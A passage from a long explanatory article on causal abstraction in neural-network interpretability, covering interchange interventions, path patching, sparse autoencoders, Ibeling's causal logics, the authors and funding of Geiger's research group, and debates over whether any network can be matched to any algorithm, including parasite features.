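Researchers use "activation patching" for several things, including setting activations to zero and adding a chosen vector. Geiger and colleagues suggest keeping it as a broad term for any intervention on a network's internal vectors. An interchange intervention is then one specific kind, a hard intervention that takes its values from runs on other inputs. Their definition allows several source inputs at once, each supplying values for different variables.

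They test it on a hand-built network for the puzzle about matching pairs. Each of the four positions holds one of three objects, so there are only 81 possible inputs. Their code can therefore check every case, including all 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, and the algorithm matches the network each time.

Mediation analysis can then be done by comparing such interventions. In the adding algorithm, changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output from 6 to 15, a total effect of 9. If we keep the first input but give S the value 9 from the second, the output is 12, so the indirect effect through S is 6. If we switch to the second input but hold S at 3, the output is 9, so the direct effect that bypasses S is 3. S would carry the whole effect only if the indirect effect equalled the total effect for every pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues show that this condition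 is equivalent to an abstraction in which the input affects the output only through the middle variable.

*Path patching* tests the effect of one connection between two parts of a network, a sender and a receiver. It takes two runs. In the first, we run the base input, but set the sender to the value it has on the source input, hold other chosen parts at their base values, and record the receiver's value. In the second, we run the base input again and change only the receiver, setting it to the recorded value. The source input therefore affects the output only through that connection. In the paper's terms, this is an interchange intervention that takes its values from another interchange intervention.

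Sparse autoencoders fit less neatly. An encoder turns a vector of activations h into a longer list of features, and a decoder turns the features back into activations. Training reduces

$$\sum_{\text{inputs}} \Big( \big\lVert \text{dec}(\text{enc}(h)) - h \big\rVert_2 + \lambda \big\lVert \text{enc}(h) \big\rVert_1 \Big)$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second penalizes large feature values, which pushes most features to zero. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two. Geiger and colleagues write that the encoder and decoder would be a bijective translation, like a rotation, if reconstruction were perfect. In practice reconstruction is never perfect, so they treat sparse autoencoders as approximate.

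Even if real activations were reconstructed perfectly, there would be a problem because there are more features than activations. Suppose the decoder maps three features to two activations, as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Switching on the first two features produces the activations (1, 1), and so does switching on the third alone. If we switch on the third, decode, and encode again, we may get the first two instead. The features then can't all act as the separate variables that an intervention algebra requires. DAS and other rotation-based methods avoid this because they keep the number of coordinates the same.

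Geiger and colleagues fit methods into the framework without necessarily endorsing them. *Ablation* damages part of a network to see which abilities suffer. They treat it as an abstraction with an input, an output and one yes-or-no variable for whether the damage has happened, and point out that it can reveal whether the network uses a concept but not how. They also include LIME, a popular method that uses a simpler model to imitate a network's answers near a given input. Because LIME ignores the inside of the network, they treat it as an abstraction with nothing between input and output. The common language is useful mainly because researchers who use it must state which variables and interventions a claim covers, which exposes such differences between methods.

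### Ibeling's logic of causal claims

Duligur Ibeling, the second author, came to this work from logic. Ibeling's Stanford doctoral dissertation in computer science, *Probabilistic causal logics* (2024), gives axioms for formal languages that describe probability, causation, or both. Clark Barrett and Icard supervised it.

The dissertation begins with probability alone. "Rain and wind have probabilities that add up to at least 1" needs only addition, but "rain and wind are independent" needs multiplication, because it means the chance of both is the product of the two chances. Ibeling found that this difference determines how hard the reasoning is. With addition alone, deciding whether a set of statements can all be true is NP-complete, like many scheduling puzzles. With any kind of multiplication, it becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has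 a solution in the real numbers, which computer scientists believe is harder.

Ibeling then gave axioms for statements of the form "if we set X to x, Y would be y" in models without chance, and for three languages that combine causation with probability. The first language can express only what we observe, such as how often people who take a drug recover. The second adds what would happen if we gave everyone the drug. The third adds counterfactuals about individuals, such as the chance that someone who recovered with the drug would have recovered without it. In almost every causal model, the facts expressible in one language leave some questions in the next unanswered. Yet reasoning in all three languages has the same computational complexity.

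The last part connects directly to abstraction. Statisticians and social scientists often describe causation with *potential outcomes*, a table of what would happen to each person under each treatment. This approach is usually associated with Donald Rubin. Computer scientists more often use structural models, with a rule for every variable, as in this field. People have argued for years over whether the two are the same. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) shows that a structural model can represent a table of potential outcomes exactly when we can extend the table to cover every possible intervention without breaking two laws, reversibility (described earlier) and *composition*. Under composition, setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.

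Some tables break these laws, which Ibeling and Icard attribute to omitted detail. Their example uses only numbers, but we can read it as being about doses of aspirin. A patient takes a low dose and still has a headache, which a high dose would have cured. If we merge the two doses into "took aspirin", then in the coarse record she took aspirin and has a headache, but she would have no headache if we made her take aspirin. This breaks composition, although the detailed record is consistent.

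They proved that every failure can be explained in this way, because any potential-outcome model is a constructive abstraction of a more detailed one that obeys the structural laws. The proof guarantees only that such a model exists, so the missing detail need not correspond to anything real. The example also works only because the detailed table omits what happens when we give the low dose. If the table included this, "made to take aspirin" would have two conflicting outcomes, and no coarse table could contain that treatment. Statisticians already rule this out by assuming that a treatment has no hidden versions with different effects. In the 2025 paper's terms, this assumption is a condition on when we may merge values.

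Ibeling and Icard used the same approach to find a hidden assumption in a well-known method for drug trials in which some people ignore their instructions. The method estimates the average effect on those who would follow instructions either way. It usually assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they are told, and that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment taken. Ibeling and Icard constructed models that satisfy both assumptions, in which the method always gives an effect of one half while the true effect ranges from one half to three quarters. The method also requires the outcome of taking the drug to equal the outcome of being assigned the drug and taking it. Its inventors had introduced this equality as notation. The equality follows from the second assumption if composition holds, so researchers who relied on it were using a structural law without saying so.

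Abstraction is more demanding when the models are probabilistic. In an example from the 2023 version of the theory paper, a treatment has no effect on survival in the simple model, and half of the patients survive with or without it. In the detailed model, patients with a certain gene survive only without the treatment, and those who lack the gene survive only with it. If half of the patients have the gene, the survival rate is again 50% with or without the treatment. An experiment can't distinguish the two models, but they differ on whether a treated patient who survived would have died without the treatment. Ibeling and Icard therefore define abstraction so that the models must also assign the same probabilities to such counterfactuals.

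The 2025 paper leaves out probability because the networks it covers are deterministic. It resembles Ibeling's work in the form of its mathematics. Ibeling and Icard had asked when a table of outcomes could have come from a structural model, and the paper's theorem on intervention algebras answers a similar question about when a set of edits could have come from ordinary variables. Both answers are short lists of laws, a standard kind of result in logic. The paper doesn't record which author proved what.

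Ibeling published this research mostly at AI conferences. ML Anthology's undated list, *Ibeling, Duligur*, has six papers from 2018 to 2025, and Icard is the only co-author on the first five.

### The eleven authors

The paper lists its authors' affiliations but not their degrees, so the degrees below come from their professional records. A dash marks an author who is unclassified in the count.

| Author | Highest degree | Field | Affiliation on the paper |
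|---|---|---|---|
| Atticus Geiger | Doctorate (2023) | Linguistics, with a dissertation on causal abstraction | Pr(Ai)²R Group |
| Duligur Ibeling | Doctorate (2024) | Computer science, with a dissertation in logic | Stanford |
| Amir Zur | – | – | Pr(Ai)²R Group |
| Maheep Chaudhary | – | – | Pr(Ai)²R Group |
| Sonakshi Chauhan | – | – | Pr(Ai)²R Group |
| Jing Huang | Doctoral research | Language models | Stanford |
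| Aryaman Arora | Bachelor's (doctorate begun in 2023) | Computer science and linguistics | Stanford |
| Zhengxuan Wu | Doctorate (2026) | Computer science | Stanford |
| Noah Goodman | Doctorate (2003) | Mathematics | Stanford |
| Christopher Potts | Doctorate (2003) | Linguistics | Stanford |
| Thomas Icard | Doctorate | Philosophy | Stanford |

Goodman earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and then moved into cognitive science. He is now a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford. His degree meets the rule for formal training, although his later career has focused more on how people think than on pure mathematics.

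Judging by research record, Huang belongs with the computer scientists. Huang's first doctoral project was a program for solving cryptic crosswords. Later work, much of it with Potts and the computer scientist Diyi Yang, includes a benchmark for methods that separate the concepts in a language model's activations and the study that used causal variables to predict a model's errors.

Two of the eleven authors, Goodman and Icard, are formally trained if only degree titles count. Including logic-based computer science adds Ibeling, which makes three. The full rule also includes dissertations on causal inference, which adds Geiger and makes four. Counting linguistics as well would add Potts and make five. Zur, Chaudhary and Chauhan could add at most three to any of these totals.

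Under the full rule, two of the three authors in 2023, Geiger and Icard, already qualified. Of the eight people who joined later, only Ibeling and Goodman are known to qualify. Several of the others had built or tested the methods that the longer paper redescribes. The growing theory required more people with formal training, but more programmers joined as well.

The number of authors overstates the number of paid posts in causal abstraction. Goodman, Potts and Icard are professors who work on many other subjects, and a doctoral student may have spent a few weeks on the paper or most of a year. The four authors outside Stanford are more likely to have held jobs in causal abstraction itself, since they all belonged to Geiger's grant-funded research group.

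## A grant-funded research group and its director's move to Goodfire

Atticus Geiger started the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, or Pr(Ai)²R, in October 2023, two months before he finished his doctorate. According to his April 2024 CV, the group was a remote non-profit that he set up with a grant from Open Philanthropy. It did interpretability research based on theories of causality and abstraction, and it offered remote internships to students in different countries.

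### One grant or two?

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $737,000 over two years for work led by Geiger. It lists the purposes as interpretability research, open-source course materials on mechanistic interpretability, and a mentorship programme. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* dates the award to September 2024.

This was probably the group's second grant. The CV from April 2024 already lists Open Philanthropy funding for 2023–2025, and at least one engineer had started work in October 2023. A two-year grant from September 2024 would also run until 2026, not 2025. In his 2025 paper with Pîslar and Magliacane, Geiger thanks Open Philanthropy for "grants". The funder recording a single grant a year late could explain the early dates, but not the plural. The size of the first grant is unclear, so $737,000 is best treated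 as the minimum the group received.

The same funder supported David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists him among 24 recipients of about $14.5 million in April 2022 but does not give individual amounts. Northeastern later received another $562,128 over two years for his research on large language models, or about $281,000 a year, compared with $368,500 a year for Geiger's group.

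The larger grant didn't necessarily pay for more researchers. A university usually pays most of a professor's salary, although it also takes a share of grants for overheads. Geiger's group had no university supporting it, so its grants presumably had to cover the director's salary as well as everyone else's.

### Who worked there

Maheep Chaudhary's job is the best documented. According to an undated profile that covers events into 2025, Chaudhary was an alignment research engineer at the group from October 2023 to September 2024, supervised by Geiger. Chaudhary had a bachelor's degree in electronics and communication engineering and was also taking a master's in artificial intelligence in Singapore for the first eight months, so the post was probably part-time for most of the year. With Geiger, Chaudhary tested how well publicly available sparse autoencoders separate different facts in GPT-2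 small. Chaudhary then did a research internship at Oxford, and since June 2025 has been a machine learning engineer at Algoverse, an AI research organisation.

Amir Zur came from Stanford with a bachelor's in linguistics and a master's in computer science. Zur's 2023 honours thesis was titled *Causal Abstraction for Interpretable, Debiased, and Accessible Language Models*. On a homepage that runs to autumn 2024, Zur describes studying how language models make decisions while generating text, but gives no job title or terms for the time at the group. Zur became a data scientist at Microsoft in August 2024 and by spring 2026 was back at Stanford, teaching a course on interpretability.

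Sonakshi Chauhan wrote a 2024 workshop paper with Geiger about GPT-2 small. After training on logical reasoning, the model gathered information from a sentence at its punctuation marks. Chauhan and Chaudhary later continued this work with other researchers. It is unclear what Chauhan had studied or whether the group paid for the work.

Neither Chaudhary nor Zur meets the rule for formal training. Zur's thesis doesn't count because it was an undergraduate thesis. That leaves Chauhan as the only one of the 2025 theory paper's 11 authors who could still add to the count. Chaudhary and Zur had both left by the end of September 2024, the month of the $737,000 award, so the grant mostly paid for other people's work.

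### Describing one network with several algorithms

The combined models that Pîslar and colleagues proposed divide the inputs into groups and compute a different intermediate variable P for each. In one of their illustrations, a network that adds three numbers from 1 to 10 chooses its method by the size of x:

$$P = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \le 3 \\ y+z & \text{if } 3 < x \le 6 \\ x+y+z & \text{if } x > 6 \end{cases}$$

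The last line is the empty hypothesis, which fits any network that adds correctly. Pîslar and colleagues therefore define the *strength* of a combined model as the share of inputs assigned to other hypotheses. Here x is above 6 for four of its ten values, so the strength is 60%. A researcher can always make an explanation more accurate by assigning the inputs it fits poorly to the empty hypothesis, but this lowers the strength.

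To find the groups, they follow these steps:

1. For each candidate algorithm, use DAS to find directions that carry its variable.
2. Swap those directions between every pair of inputs, both ways round. Link the pair with a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed and 0.5 if only one does.
3. Start with the inputs that have the most links, and keep adding inputs as long as the share of successful swaps stays above a chosen threshold.
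4. Assign the largest resulting group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with what is left.

For the addition task, this meant 1,000 inputs, or 499,500 pairs. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one successful combination of hypotheses was that the network carried only y for some inputs and x + y for others. It covered more inputs than either hypothesis alone when at least 90% of swaps had to succeed. At a threshold of 80%, combining hypotheses no longer helped.

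The results were clearer on true-or-false formulas such as "not (not X and Y)". The obvious way to evaluate this formula is from the inside out. Another is to use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside the brackets, giving "X or not Y". In layer 10, one combination covered 88% of the inputs without a failed swap, while each of its parts covered less than half. According to this combination, for some inputs the layer stores only whether there is a "not" in front of X, and for others it has already applied both the inner and the outer "not" to X. This would make sense if the network has got further with some formulas than with others by that layer.

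Choosing the inputs after seeing which swaps succeed makes any hypothesis look better. For example, the imaginary right-first network adds y and z before adding x, so the hypothesis that it stores x + y is false. Yet every swap succeeds among the 100 inputs in which x equals z, so a search for the largest perfectly matched group would find that this false hypothesis fits 10% of the inputs. The 88% result is far above that, but the baseline is probably higher for true-or-false formulas, because a wrong hypothesis is more likely to predict the right answer when there are only two.

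The procedure also tests swaps only within each group. If a combined model splits the inputs into two equal groups, about half of all possible swaps don't count towards its score. Swaps between groups would be hard to score because a variable that is active in one group has no value in the other. A perfect score for a combined model is therefore a weaker result than a perfect score for a single algorithm.

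### Sorting inputs by where an explanation works

The right-first network's largest matching group contains exactly the inputs for which x + y happens to equal y + z, a strong hint that the network really stores y + z. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li Puyin, Jiyuan Tan and colleagues, including Icard and Geiger, develop a method that uses such hints.

They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that any failed swap is a fault in the explanation, not in the network's performance. They then choose a candidate location and link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Finding the largest fully linked group could take impractically long, so they search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group, using either human-supplied labels or features from a sparse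 autoencoder. If the classifier works on new inputs, the group probably reflects something real about the network.

Their first test used GPT-2 small, which they trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a fact about whether two input symbols are the same. The network got 99.7% of test problems right. Their first hypothesis had only one variable, the final answer. Using DAS, they found the answer almost perfectly at the end of the input, but they also found an earlier location, in layer 7, where 78% of swaps succeeded.

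Sorting the inputs explained the 78%. Swaps succeeded among inputs for which "A and B" was false, and also among those for which it was true, but often failed between the two groups. When "A and B" is false, the answer is simply C, so a location that stores only C can pass for one that stores the answer. When "A and B" is true, the answer is true whatever C is. A short calculation supports this reading. If the location held only C, a swap would fail when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B":

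$$\tfrac12 \times \left(2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34\right) = \tfrac{3}{16}$$

That predicts an accuracy of about 81%, close to the 78% they observed.

The researchers then treated "A and B" as a separate variable and found it almost perfectly at another location in layer 7. A weaker signal for it appeared in layer 5, and sorting the inputs there separated a group in which A was always false. Two rounds of sorting had recovered the whole algorithm, starting from the answer alone. The researchers also concluded that the network did not use "(A or C) and (B or C)", a different calculation that always gives the same result. But they already knew A, B and C and could label every input with them, so the groups were much easier to recognise than they would be in a task nobody understands.

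The second test builds on Geiger's work with Yoav Gur-Arieh and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University. Their paper, *Mixing Mechanisms*, which ML Anthology lists under ICLR 2026, is about how a model retrieves a name or object from a list of statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". To answer "Who filled a cup?", the model might work out the position of the matching statement and then look up the name there. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that swapping the position worked well for statements near the beginning or end of the list, but much less well for those in the middle.

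*Bucketing the Good Apples* reproduces this with lists of ten statements and a small Gemma model that answered over 98% of questions correctly. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were linked. Based on the swaps alone, the sorting put questions about the first three statements and the last one mostly in the well-explained group, and questions about the other six mostly outside it. When the researchers used the statement's position to pick new inputs that the explanation should fit, 90% of swaps among them succeeded. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%, so the activations contain some information about where the explanation works beyond the statement's position.

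The third test is less clearly a success. The researchers looked for directions in Llama-3.1 8B that encode a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone. They used a version of DAS trained to separate these attributes, but the directions it found worked on only 14.3% of swaps with new data. Sorting produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with about 98% accuracy. But replacing one English-speaking city's language with another's should leave the answer unchanged, so directions with no effect would score just as well. The researchers conclude that the directions preserve a coarse distinction between major languages, but the directions may hardly encode language at all. Requiring some swaps in each group to change the answer, as in the 2021 experiments on BERT, would help distinguish these two explanations.

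The method still needs someone to propose a task and a first hypothesis. The researchers have mostly tried it with one variable at a time, and they expect large, well-explained groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### The move to Goodfire

Geiger wrote that paper as an employee of Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. He probably joined in or shortly before autumn 2025. According to Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures*, he was one of three people who lectured for the company at Stanford that autumn. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), published that September by Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, still lists him under his research group, but affiliations on papers are often out of date by publication.

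It is less clear what became of the group. A copy of Geiger's homepage from January 2026 still lists him as its principal investigator. He may have kept both roles for a while, or may not have updated the page. The two-year grant would have run until about September 2026, and there is no public explanation of what happened to any money left when he moved.

Goodfire is a much larger employer. Its engineer Mark Bissell said in *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast from early 2026, that it had more than 40 staff. The company had just raised $150 million, about 200 times the group's known grant, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. But that money pays for far more than causal abstraction. For example, Goodfire built a system for the Japanese retailer Rakuten that detects personal information in customers' queries.

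Geiger's work there is probably only partly about causal abstraction. Myra Deng, the head of product, said on the podcast that Goodfire's first tool for steering models had been less effective than prompting or fine-tuning. She named Geiger and Ekdeep Singh Lubana as steering experts who were looking for more powerful methods. AxBench, which Geiger co-wrote, had documented the same weakness.

He has also continued the older line of research. His Stanford lecture for Goodfire covered interchange interventions and DAS, and ended with a case study of "lookback mechanisms". *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, his other ICLR 2026 paper, which he wrote with Nikhil Prakash, Bau and five others, describes these mechanisms. Following a story may require a model to keep what a character believes separate from what is true. Roughly, a lookback lets the model retrieve information from earlier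 in the text when it becomes relevant. The lecture used this work to teach how to design counterfactuals, which means choosing the base and source inputs for a swap. With a good pair, rival explanations predict different answers.

Geiger is the only person at Goodfire whose formal training and work on causal abstraction are both clear. In an undated description, Goodfire mentions founding members of interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from companies such as Palantir, but no philosophers, logicians or specialists in causal inference. Some of the professors or researchers could still have relevant degrees, so this is only weak evidence that Geiger is the only one.

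Goodfire also helped organise a new interpretability course at Stanford in spring 2026. Geiger taught it with Icard, Zur and Jing Huang, and the company supplied the course manager. The syllabus included the theory of causal abstraction, mediation analysis and DAS, and Bau gave a guest lecture. Stanford received over 200 applications, far more than the organisers expected. They raised the limit on places but said they didn't have enough staff, project mentors or computing power to take everyone.

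## The argument that any network can be matched to any algorithm

Every use of DAS depends on which alignment maps we allow. The 2025 theory paper left this question open, because its theorem on translations holds for any invertible map, however contrived. Philosophers of computation already knew that a free choice of mapping can cause a lot of trouble.

Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄, as it warms up, and a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. If we map r₁ and r₃ to A, and r₂ and r₄ to B, the rock goes through the program's steps in the right order. We could do the same for any other program of that length. Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in 1988, and John Searle made another in 1992, about the wall behind him running a word processor. If they are right, we learn almost nothing about a system from being told that it implements a particular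 program.

David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also stand in the right causal relations. This rules out the rock, because it only goes through one sequence of states and the mapping doesn't specify what would have happened if it had started in state B. Interchange interventions seem to test for the causal relations Chalmers required, because they change one part and check what follows.

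### The theorem and why it holds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this requirement isn't enough if the alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. In that case, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it, on every interchange intervention. They make five assumptions:

1. We could list all the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
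2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so its activations always identify the input.
3. From every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. Its neurons can follow the order of the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random and the arithmetic is exact. This assumption sounds the most demanding, since a network could easily throw information away. The researchers also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

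The proof is easiest to follow with the false hypothesis from the first section. The right-first network adds y and z before it adds x, and we want to make it appear to store S = x + y. Suppose the inputs are digits from 0 to 9 and the layer we examine keeps enough detail to identify all three. There are 1,000 possible combinations, so we can give each one a three-digit code. Our alignment map describes the layer with two new coordinates and writes the whole code into both. The base (1, 3, 5) becomes (135, 135), and the source (4, 5, 6) becomes (456, 456).

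We swap the first coordinate, which is supposed to carry S. The result is (456, 135), a pair that no input produces. We can read from it which swap took place, and for that swap the algorithm outputs 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. An invertible map also has to turn this pair back into activations. Nothing so far determines which ones, so we choose activations that never occur normally and that make the rest of the network output 14. After we do this for all 999,000 mixed pairs, the false hypothesis scores 100%.

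In general, the map φ needs two properties. On activations h and h′ from real inputs, each coordinate i must identify the input by itself:

$$h \neq h' \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(h)_i \neq \phi(h')_i \quad\text{for every } i$$

For any mixture m that a swap creates, the rest of the network must then give the algorithm's answer:

$$\text{Rest}\big(\phi^{-1}(m)\big) = \text{the algorithm's answer to the swap that created } m$$

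There are always enough suitable activations for the swaps. By the third assumption, at least one setting of the activations produces each answer, and because networks are continuous, all the settings in a region around it produce the same answer. That region contains uncountably many points, and the swaps can use only countably many of them. For algorithms with variables in several layers, Sutter and colleagues build the map one layer at a time and use the leftover coordinates to record the earlier variables.

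In this construction, we add 4 and 5 when we build the map, and the network only outputs the answer. A rotation of two coordinates couldn't hold a table of such answers, because it has only one adjustable angle.

The theorem applies only when the network and the algorithm solve the same task, so the popular summary, that any network matches any algorithm, slightly overstates it. This condition does little to help interpretability researchers, who usually already know that the network gets the right answers and want to know which of several algorithms it uses.

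### Matching networks that can't do the task

Even if a map exists, it might be impossible to find in practice. To test this, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can learn complicated functions and be run backwards. They trained it the same way as a rotation and measured interchange intervention accuracy on new data.

They first returned to the puzzle about two pairs of matching or non-matching objects. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and got more than 99% of answers right. With rotations, the accuracy for the obvious algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found in the original DAS experiments. One could take this as evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. With the reversible network, the algorithm matched almost perfectly in every layer, including the third.

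They then tried untrained networks. For language models, they used Pythia, a family of small models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm stores whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses that to pick the answer.

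| Network | Can it do the task? | Accuracy under swaps, flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect in all layers |
| Matching pairs, random weights | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia, 31 to 410 million parameters, random weights | No | 100% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters, fully trained | Yes | Nearly perfect |

The largest Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage. The two smallest models never learned the task. They still matched the algorithm after training, though less well than when their weights were random.

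These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Swapping an input with itself doesn't change the activations, so a network that gets that input wrong will still get it wrong. A perfect score on a sample of swaps is still possible because most swaps combine different inputs, and in those cases the map can add the ability that the network lacks.

One algorithm stores the first of the four objects and does everything else in the final step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than chance, with every kind of map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but gradient descent may not find it. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training data from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the reversible network reached over 99% on those examples, probably just by memorizing them.

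They also trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, where its accuracy was low. This is their most useful experiment for anyone who wants to keep using causal abstraction, because it suggests that this kind of test can detect a contrived map.

The *dilemma* in the title is which maps to allow. If we allow only rotations, we assume that networks store information along straight directions, which may be false, but if we allow any map, we learn nothing. Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive that a linear map's accuracy on the largest Pythia model rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, but they say they can't turn this into an argument. Probing raised the same difficulty, and researchers argued for years about how powerful a probe should be without settling it.

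### Accepting the theorem and asking more of an explanation

Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard responded a month later in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They did not dispute the proof, and they recognized the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments, a connection Sutter and colleagues had not made.

Under their own principle, "no computation without abstraction", a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation into new variables. The principle doesn't limit the translation, and they use a small circuit to show how strange the results can be.

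The circuit solves the puzzle about matching pairs. The natural algorithm computes B₁ (does the first pair match?) and B₂ (does the second?), and answers "true" if B₁ and B₂ are the same. The circuit has two different variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it. D₂ works out the final answer from all four objects in one step, and the output copies D₂. We can still translate the circuit into the algorithm:

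$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = \begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } D_1 = D_2\\ \text{false} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is "true". If we set B₁ to false in the algorithm, the answer becomes "false". Setting D₁ alone to false in the circuit wouldn't change the output, which doesn't depend on D₁. But the translated intervention also replaces the rule for D₂ with "the second pair doesn't match", which is false here, so the circuit outputs "false" as well. The match is perfect, even though most people would say that this circuit doesn't compare the pairs separately.

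According to Geiger and colleagues, the three conditions for representation described earlier (information, use and possible misrepresentation), which draw on Harding's work, do not rule out such cases. They conclude that the circuit's "B₁" meets all three if we identify it with the whole operation of setting B₁ and not with a particular part of the circuit.

The map with the three-digit codes would also meet the three conditions. Its first coordinate identifies x + y, swapping that coordinate changes the answer as it should, and the coordinate can hold the code for a sum of 9 when the first two digits add up to 4. The conditions therefore don't block the theorem. They would exclude D₁ if "use" had to mean use without intervention, because the circuit doesn't normally use D₁.

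Geiger and colleagues instead accept the consequence. They are inclined to say that abstraction after translation is sufficient as well as necessary for implementation, so the circuit does implement the algorithm. They also see a benefit in the theorem, since it describes how to control a network through concepts that people understand. On James Woodward's account, a causal explanation should provide that kind of control.

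Geiger and colleagues think such a match may not be able to predict what the network will do. They imagine a child who can solve the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work with arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails with arrows, we would conclude that the first test hadn't shown what we thought. An explanation of a language model should likewise hold for inputs the researcher never tried, and it is more likely to if it uses variables that are natural to the network. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang, Tao and others on predicting a model's errors, where the new inputs included prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

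This answers the practical problem well. A table of 999,000 mixed pairs of digits doesn't help when somebody enters the number 12, while a rotation that has found a real variable might still work. The experiment with unfamiliar names also supports it. But the random Pythia models passed an ordinary test on new sentences, so the new inputs must differ enough from the old ones, and nobody has specified how much. Geiger and colleagues accept that this depends partly on what the explanation is for.

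The answer also has a drawback. If the right-first network implements both ways of adding, there is no longer a single correct answer to whether it adds x and y first, and we can only ask which description predicts more. Many researchers took up causal abstraction because they wanted to answer questions like the first one.

Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues found it strikingly difficult to identify the interventions they had proved to exist. This is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the matches to the other algorithms were nearly perfect, so practical difficulty offers only limited protection against matching a network to an arbitrary algorithm.

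### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not rule out false matches, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed. The restriction might have excluded few real matches, since in August 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored in a non-linear form.

Their example is a deliberately absurd grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "the woman next to the counter" is followed by "are". No competent language model follows this rule. But a model has a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. A *parasite feature* connects two such directions that the model itself does not connect.

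Suppose one neuron is −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one, and has no effect on the verb. A second neuron makes the verb plural if it is above 0. All the subjects are singular, and this neuron is −1 for all of them. If we replace a masculine base's value along the direction halfway between the two neurons with the value from a feminine source, half of the first neuron's difference of 6 is added to the second neuron. The second neuron rises from −1 to 2, and the verb becomes plural.

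A rotation can never transfer more than half of the difference. If the gender neuron only varied between −0.5 and 0.5, the second neuron would rise to just −0.5, and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can also stretch the activations, so it can transfer any multiple k of the difference:

$$\text{new verb value} = \text{old verb value} + k \times (\text{source gender} - \text{base gender})$$

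With k = 3, the verb value reaches 2 again. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the variation within each group, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023 are a special case.

The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on only two of the coordinates, which is slightly more flexible than standard DAS. This was enough to make gender control whether verbs were singular or plural in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Ordinary testing would immediately rule out gender as the explanation, since the model doesn't use plural verbs after "the woman".

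Their second case is harder to dismiss because it involves a hypothesis researchers had taken seriously. Standard DAS could not find a variable for carrying a one in Llama-3.1 8B, although the model adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. The slightly more flexible map seemed to find it, and swapping the carry with that map worked well on new data.

Sutter and colleagues then found that, within the two coordinates, sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. With a genuine variable, for whether the subject is singular or plural, the same direction both separated the two cases and changed the output. Removing the two coordinates entirely lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. Llama's addition therefore hardly depends on these coordinates,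 although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama may still have a carry variable in some non-linear form.

The false carry variable passed the test on new data, which weakens the case for relying on that test alone. A match would be more convincing if it held on very different inputs, if the network needed the directions, and if the direction that separates the inputs was also the one that changes the output.

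The definition of a parasite feature still needs work because it requires the two directions to be "causally independent" in the model, a term Sutter and colleagues say they use informally. Gender and verb number are an easy case because we know English grammar. It is less clear how to judge whether two directions are independent in a task that nobody understands, which is where a researcher would most want to know.

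### Tests that make different demands

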